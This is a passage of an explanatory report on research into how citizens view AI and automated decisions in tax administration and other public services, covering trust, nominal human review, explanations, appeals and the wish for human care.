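Neither experiment can predict how much tax people would evade in real life. The participants were mostly young and risked little, and the German instructions did not mention tax. Employers and banks also report much of people's real income, so there is less they could lie about. The results are most relevant to income that only the taxpayer knows about, such as cash payments.

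Both experiments found more cheating against machines when people couldn't judge the risk. In the tax game, players didn't know how often the inspectors checked. Tax authorities also keep their risk filters secret, which could encourage some people to risk cheating. But publishing the thresholds would let people claim just below them. An authority could avoid both problems by telling people that it checks some returns at random and examines large or unusual claims more often, without revealing its thresholds.

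## Why people want a person involved

Even people who think AI is less biased than auditors, like the participants in the Belgian experiments, may want a person involved for other reasons. A person might give taxpayers more control over a decision or a way to object to it, consider unusual circumstances, be held responsible for mistakes, or make taxpayers feel that somebody cares about their case.

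Experiments give good evidence that people want a person involved so that they have a way to object, and some evidence that they want one for the sake of control. The evidence is mixed on whether they want a person to consider unusual circumstances, and the case that they want one for responsibility and care rests mainly on argument. Few of the experiments concern tax, and much of the evidence comes from decisions about welfare, schools, permits and court cases.

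### More trust but less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed the answers of 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read three short scenarios, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. The researchers randomly assigned one of five versions of each scenario. In one version, people did the work, with delays, mistakes or inconsistent results. In another, AI made it faster and more consistent. The other three versions described the same benefits and added a warning:

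- nobody could understand how the AI reached its decisions
- the state had come to depend on the AI and lost the human expertise to check it
- people could hardly challenge the AI's decisions

Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of lost control on scales from 1 to 7. The questions about control asked whether the country was losing control over important government decisions, and whether "anonymous forces" made decisions that affected their lives.

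Across the three scenarios, describing AI's benefits raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but also raised people's sense of lost control from 4.14 to 4.50. Adding a warning raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4 and lowered trust to about 2.7, below its level in the version without AI. The tax scenario alone showed the same pattern.

| Version of the tax scenario | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
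|---|---|---|
| Officials check returns | 3.31 | 3.98 |
| AI checks returns first, with benefits | 3.72 | 4.33 |
| Same AI, but the state depends on it | 2.76 | 5.48 |
| Same AI, but people can hardly challenge it | 2.74 | 5.42 |
| Same AI, but nobody understands its decisions | 2.66 | 5.48 |

All three warnings clearly lowered trust in the tax scenario. In the welfare scenario, the warnings about dependence and about challenging decisions lowered it less, and chance could explain those differences.

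Trust rose after people read about AI's benefits partly because of how the researchers described the alternative. The version with officials mentioned tedious work, human error and late refunds, while the favourable AI version mentioned no drawbacks. One of the two trust questions also asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that AI made refunds much faster.

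The loss of control is more surprising, because the favourable tax scenario said only that AI checked each return first, not that officials could no longer correct the result. But the questions were about control over government in general, so Karin Holt could feel that her country was losing control to machines and still find it easy to get her own €600 bill corrected.

Among people who read about human decision-making, 45.4% wanted the state to use more AI. The share was lower, at 23%, among those who read about AI's benefits, probably because many of them thought the state in the scenario already used enough. After a warning, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted the state to use less AI.

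The paper gives 45.4% both as the share of people who wanted more AI and as the share who felt a lack of control in the version without AI. The statistical models in its appendix support the first figure, since they imply shares of about 45% for tax, 55% for welfare and 32% for bail, an average of 44%. The figure for control is plausible too, since the average rating was just above the midpoint of the scale. But two unrelated questions are unlikely to produce the same percentage, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

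Wuttke and colleagues fear a "failure by success", in which early savings encourage governments to use more AI until people notice the risks and lose trust. The experiment compared people who read different texts at about the same time, so it can't show whether trust will change this way over time.

### When an auditor signs without reading

In the tax scenario about challenging decisions, human review exists in name only. A human auditor has to sign every assessment, but after staff cuts, the remaining auditors receive far too many to read, so they approve most without review. AI also does the first review of any objection. Taxpayers have a right to human review only if they go to court, which is slow and expensive, so most mistakes remain.

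The auditor's signature did not reassure participants who knew that nobody had read the assessment. Their trust averaged 2.74, compared with 3.72 among people who read only about the AI's benefits. According to the appendix model, about 65% of them wanted the state to use less AI, compared with about 15% of those who read about officials.

However, the scenario can't show how much the unread signature mattered by itself, because participants also read about staff cuts, automated objections and expensive court cases. They read that the system was a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus" and that an "anonymous machine" made the important decisions. This wording is very close to the question about "anonymous forces", so some participants may have been repeating what they had just read.

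The warnings also had overlapping effects. In a pre-test with 301 other participants, the warning about challenging decisions lowered people's confidence that they could challenge an unfair decision by 0.90 points, and the warning about opacity lowered it by 0.80. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike AI with serious defects, but not which defect bothers them most.

Research on courts suggests that people may accept nominal review if nobody tells them about its consequences. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to judge sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human after reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. An earlier version of the study compared thorough reviews with brief ones, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

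Participants considered decisions by the algorithm alone less fair than human decisions. Adding a human reviewer, even one who did very little, removed this difference among White and conservative participants but only reduced it among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a badly flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

These results are compatible with the UK experiment. People who read about a brief review can still assume that the reviewer would notice a serious mistake, but participants in that experiment read a tax scenario in which mistakes usually went uncorrected. A tax authority might therefore win acceptance by having an official sign each assessment, then lose it when auditors or journalists discover that officials don't read what they sign. Public approval is also poor evidence that a review works.

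### How much human work people consider fair

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) looked more closely at how much an official has to do for people to see a procedure as fair. They recruited 1,598 people in the US through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about police searches in areas where violence seemed likely, school admissions, and the placement of refugees where they might find work. The level of human involvement varied between participants but was the same in all three scenarios for each person. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

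| Who decides | Fairness | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human who uses an algorithm but always analyses the case too | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm that no human can overrule | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred a procedure in which both the human and the algorithm did the full analysis. They rated the fully automated procedure lowest, though still above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The gap between the highest and lowest fairness ratings was about a third of a standard deviation, so most people did not find full automation outrageous. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between a human working alone and one who usually followed the algorithm.

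Much of the combined procedure's advantage over a human working alone disappeared when the researchers took accuracy ratings into account, because people expected two analyses to produce a better result than one. But the lower rating for full automation stayed about the same. Participants thought the algorithm was roughly as accurate as a human working alone and still considered it less fair, so they objected to something other than mistakes.

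The order of the questions weakens this analysis. Participants rated fairness before accuracy, so someone who had just called a procedure fair may have been inclined to call it accurate as well. The sample was also younger, more educated and more male than the US population.

Context also mattered. In the police scenario, participants rated a human officer (4.51) and the algorithm (4.50) almost equally. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that low trust in the police may explain this. If so, taxpayers who distrust auditors may see little benefit in having one decide.

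The procedure that people considered fairest saves a tax authority no work, since an official still has to analyse every case. An authority that wants to save time would have to use something closer to the third procedure, in which an official can always step in but usually doesn't. People rated that procedure as fair as ordinary human decisions, but nobody told them how many mistakes the official would miss. That number should matter more to an authority than the fairness rating.

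### What a good explanation can replace

People may want an official involved partly because they want an explanation, which software can also provide. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with 4,250 people in Germany, chosen to match the population in age, gender and education. They read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student who applied for a master's course.

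Each participant then saw the authority's decision. Some decisions had a human signature, while others had no signature and stated that they were entirely automated. The researchers also varied the reasons. In the daycare scenario, for example, the mother received a refusal with one of the following:

- no reason
- a statement that the authority had followed the applicable regulations
- the general rule for allocating places
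- the rule and the fact that the centres she had chosen were full
- the rule and a statement that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away

Participants rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, both on scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table compares each result with the result for a human decision that gave no reason, after adjusting for differences between participants.

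| Reason | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| A reference to the regulations | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| The facts that led to the decision | +0.82 | +0.64 |
| What would have changed the decision | +0.74 | +0.53 |

When no reason was given, people rated the automated decision 0.58 points lower than the human one. An individual reason shrank the gap to about 0.2 points. Individual reasons also made human decisions seem fairer, but helped automated ones more. The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance in the asylum and university scenarios, but was still clear in the daycare scenario.

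An automated decision with an individual reason also scored higher than a human decision with no reason or only a general one. So Holt might think a signed bill that cited only the tax code was less fair than an automated bill that showed where its figure came from. EU law already gives people a right to this kind of explanation for some automated decisions.

The reference to the regulations gave applicants no information about their case, yet it made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. This is a reason for caution, because an authority could use an empty explanation, like a nominal signature, to make a decision more acceptable without improving it.

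The reasons in the experiment were also simple and, as far as participants knew, true. Henning and Langenbach point out that explanations may work less well for decisions that involve discretion or depend on statistical correlations. Explaining why Holt deserves a penalty for carelessness is much harder than explaining why €11,000 is larger than €9,000.

### Control over the decision

The UK experiment supports the idea that people fear losing control, although it measured control over government rather than over their own cases. The US experiment also fits this idea. People liked full automation least, the only procedure in which no human could overrule the algorithm. But the procedures also differed in how much work the human did, so the power to overrule may not be the whole explanation.

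In a Norwegian study, *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, Schmager, Grøder and colleagues (2024) showed 20 people a prototype welfare website in 2022. The site gave users more control over their own data by asking for permission to use AI to predict how long someone would be on sick leave, so that staff could concentrate on the people who most needed help. It also explained which data the AI would use and showed where a case handler took part.

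Of the 20 participants, 19 agreed. Many trusted the government enough that the details mattered little to them, and one said, "I don't have time to read all this, but I trust the government." They could also refuse without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. Taxpayers can rarely refuse to have software process their returns, though the free-text field in Germany comes close. The study had no group that saw the same website without a case handler, so we can't tell from it how much the human involvement contributed.

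Software can give taxpayers some control without involving an official. Holt could see the website's figure before she filed, enter her refunds and get a new calculation within seconds. But if no record confirmed the refunds, someone would have to decide whether to believe her.

Public control over the whole tax system requires people who understand the software well enough to change it or switch it off, but they don't have to review each return. In the UK scenario about dependence, the tax authority had dismissed too many of these people. When it made systematic errors in self-employed people's returns, none of the remaining staff had the expertise to find the cause.

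### A way to object

The clearest evidence that people want a way to object comes from a British experiment on permits. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019. Participants repeatedly chose between two systems for issuing visas or parking permits. The researchers randomly varied the systems' accuracy, cost, openness and use of human administrators, among other features, to estimate how much each influenced people's choices.

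People were more likely to choose systems that were accurate, cheap and transparent, and that allowed appeals. They usually preferred human involvement too, but it mattered much less to them than accuracy or low cost. It also did little to make up for a system's other faults. For example, giving administrators more of the decision did not significantly reduce people's dislike of an inaccurate algorithm.

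The description included the possibility of an appeal but no promise that a person would decide it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also found, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, that the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine judges can be reduced. According to Henning and Langenbach, a right to be heard is one way to reduce it. The desire to object therefore seems partly separate from the desire for a human decision.

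Software can handle some objections well. If a taxpayer reports that her employer has corrected her salary, a program can fetch the new figure and issue a new bill. Holt's objection is harder because someone has to look for evidence beyond the website's report. That is a good practical reason to have staff decide objections, as Finnish law requires. The UK scenario suggests that people may dislike having AI review objections, but it combined AI review with so many other problems that its effect can't be isolated.

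### Attention to unusual circumstances

The strongest practical argument for involving an official is that some cases don't fit the rules. But most people in the Swedish survey accepted computers for tax returns even though they expected less individual consideration.

Evidence from other kinds of decisions also suggests that people's views of automation depend on the task. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite Nagtegaal's study of public employees' views on decisions at work. The employees thought human decisions were fairer than automated ones for complex tasks that are hard to measure, but preferred automation for simple tasks.

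In the British permit experiment, people preferred administrators to be responsible for 75% of the decision, the highest level on offer, when the rules for parking permits left little room for discretion. When permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, and the council had a lot of discretion, people preferred administrators to be responsible for only 25%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people mainly wanted officials to consider special circumstances.

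People may have worried that officials with wide discretion would favour some applicants over others. A sympathetic official might help a carer with an unusual case, but an unsympathetic one would leave a carer worse off than a fixed rule would. Taxpayers could have the same concern about auditors who can waive penalties. Participants in the experiment were not asked for their reasons. Even the system with the most human involvement left a quarter of the decision to an algorithm, so the results provide little evidence about fully human decisions.

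An authority can plan for many special circumstances. Once it knows that the booking website ignores refunds, it can add a line for refunds to the form, and software can then treat every physiotherapist correctly. A person is still needed for circumstances that nobody foresaw and for facts that require judgement, such as whether someone was too ill to file on time.

### Someone who is responsible for mistakes

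The Finnish Deputy Ombudsman argued against automated tax assessments partly because someone must answer for mistakes, but based the case on the constitution rather than on evidence about what taxpayers wanted.

None of these experiments tested responsibility by itself. The German experiment came closest, because a human signature made decisions seem fairer. But a signature also suggests that someone has read the file, and people may have cared more about that. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing everyone the same automated tax bill and telling only some of them which official was responsible for the system.

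Under the Finnish rules, officials are responsible for automated processes without deciding each case. This may be fairer to staff than requiring them to sign every bill. In the UK scenario, whoever cut the staff didn't have to sign any assessments, while the auditors were formally responsible for thousands that they had no time to read.

### Being treated with care

In *Human connection in the digital tax world*, Van de Vijver uses the ethics of care to argue for human contact. This approach to moral philosophy starts from the fact that people are vulnerable and depend on one another. Under this approach, someone with power over others should notice and respond to their needs, as well as apply the rules equally.

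A correct bill would comply with the tax code, but it would not help Holt if she was too ill to open her mail or could not afford her rent after paying it. An official who spoke to her might notice the problem and suggest instalments. A form can offer instalments too, but she would have to know she could ask for them and be well enough to fill it in.

Research on courts offers some indirect support. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found that people thought AI judges were less fair than human judges, both in their procedures and in how they treated people. Decisions that combined a human and AI scored about as well as human ones. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach mention a theory from social psychology that people take respectful treatment as a sign of their standing in the community. Being processed as a data point could therefore offend someone even if the result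 was correct.

The Norwegian participants valued having a person they could contact if necessary. This is a more modest wish than having a person decide every case, and it would cost much less to meet because most people with a simple return would never call.

However, a human official may not be caring. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the police force had few Black members. Someone who expects prejudice from an official may feel that a machine treats them with more respect. Even a caring official can do little to help without the power to act, as Amal Idrissi's case in the Netherlands shows.

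Software can do part of this work. The model at Revenue NSW protected the vulnerable people it identified, whether or not they felt cared for, but caseworkers still had to find out what each person needed.
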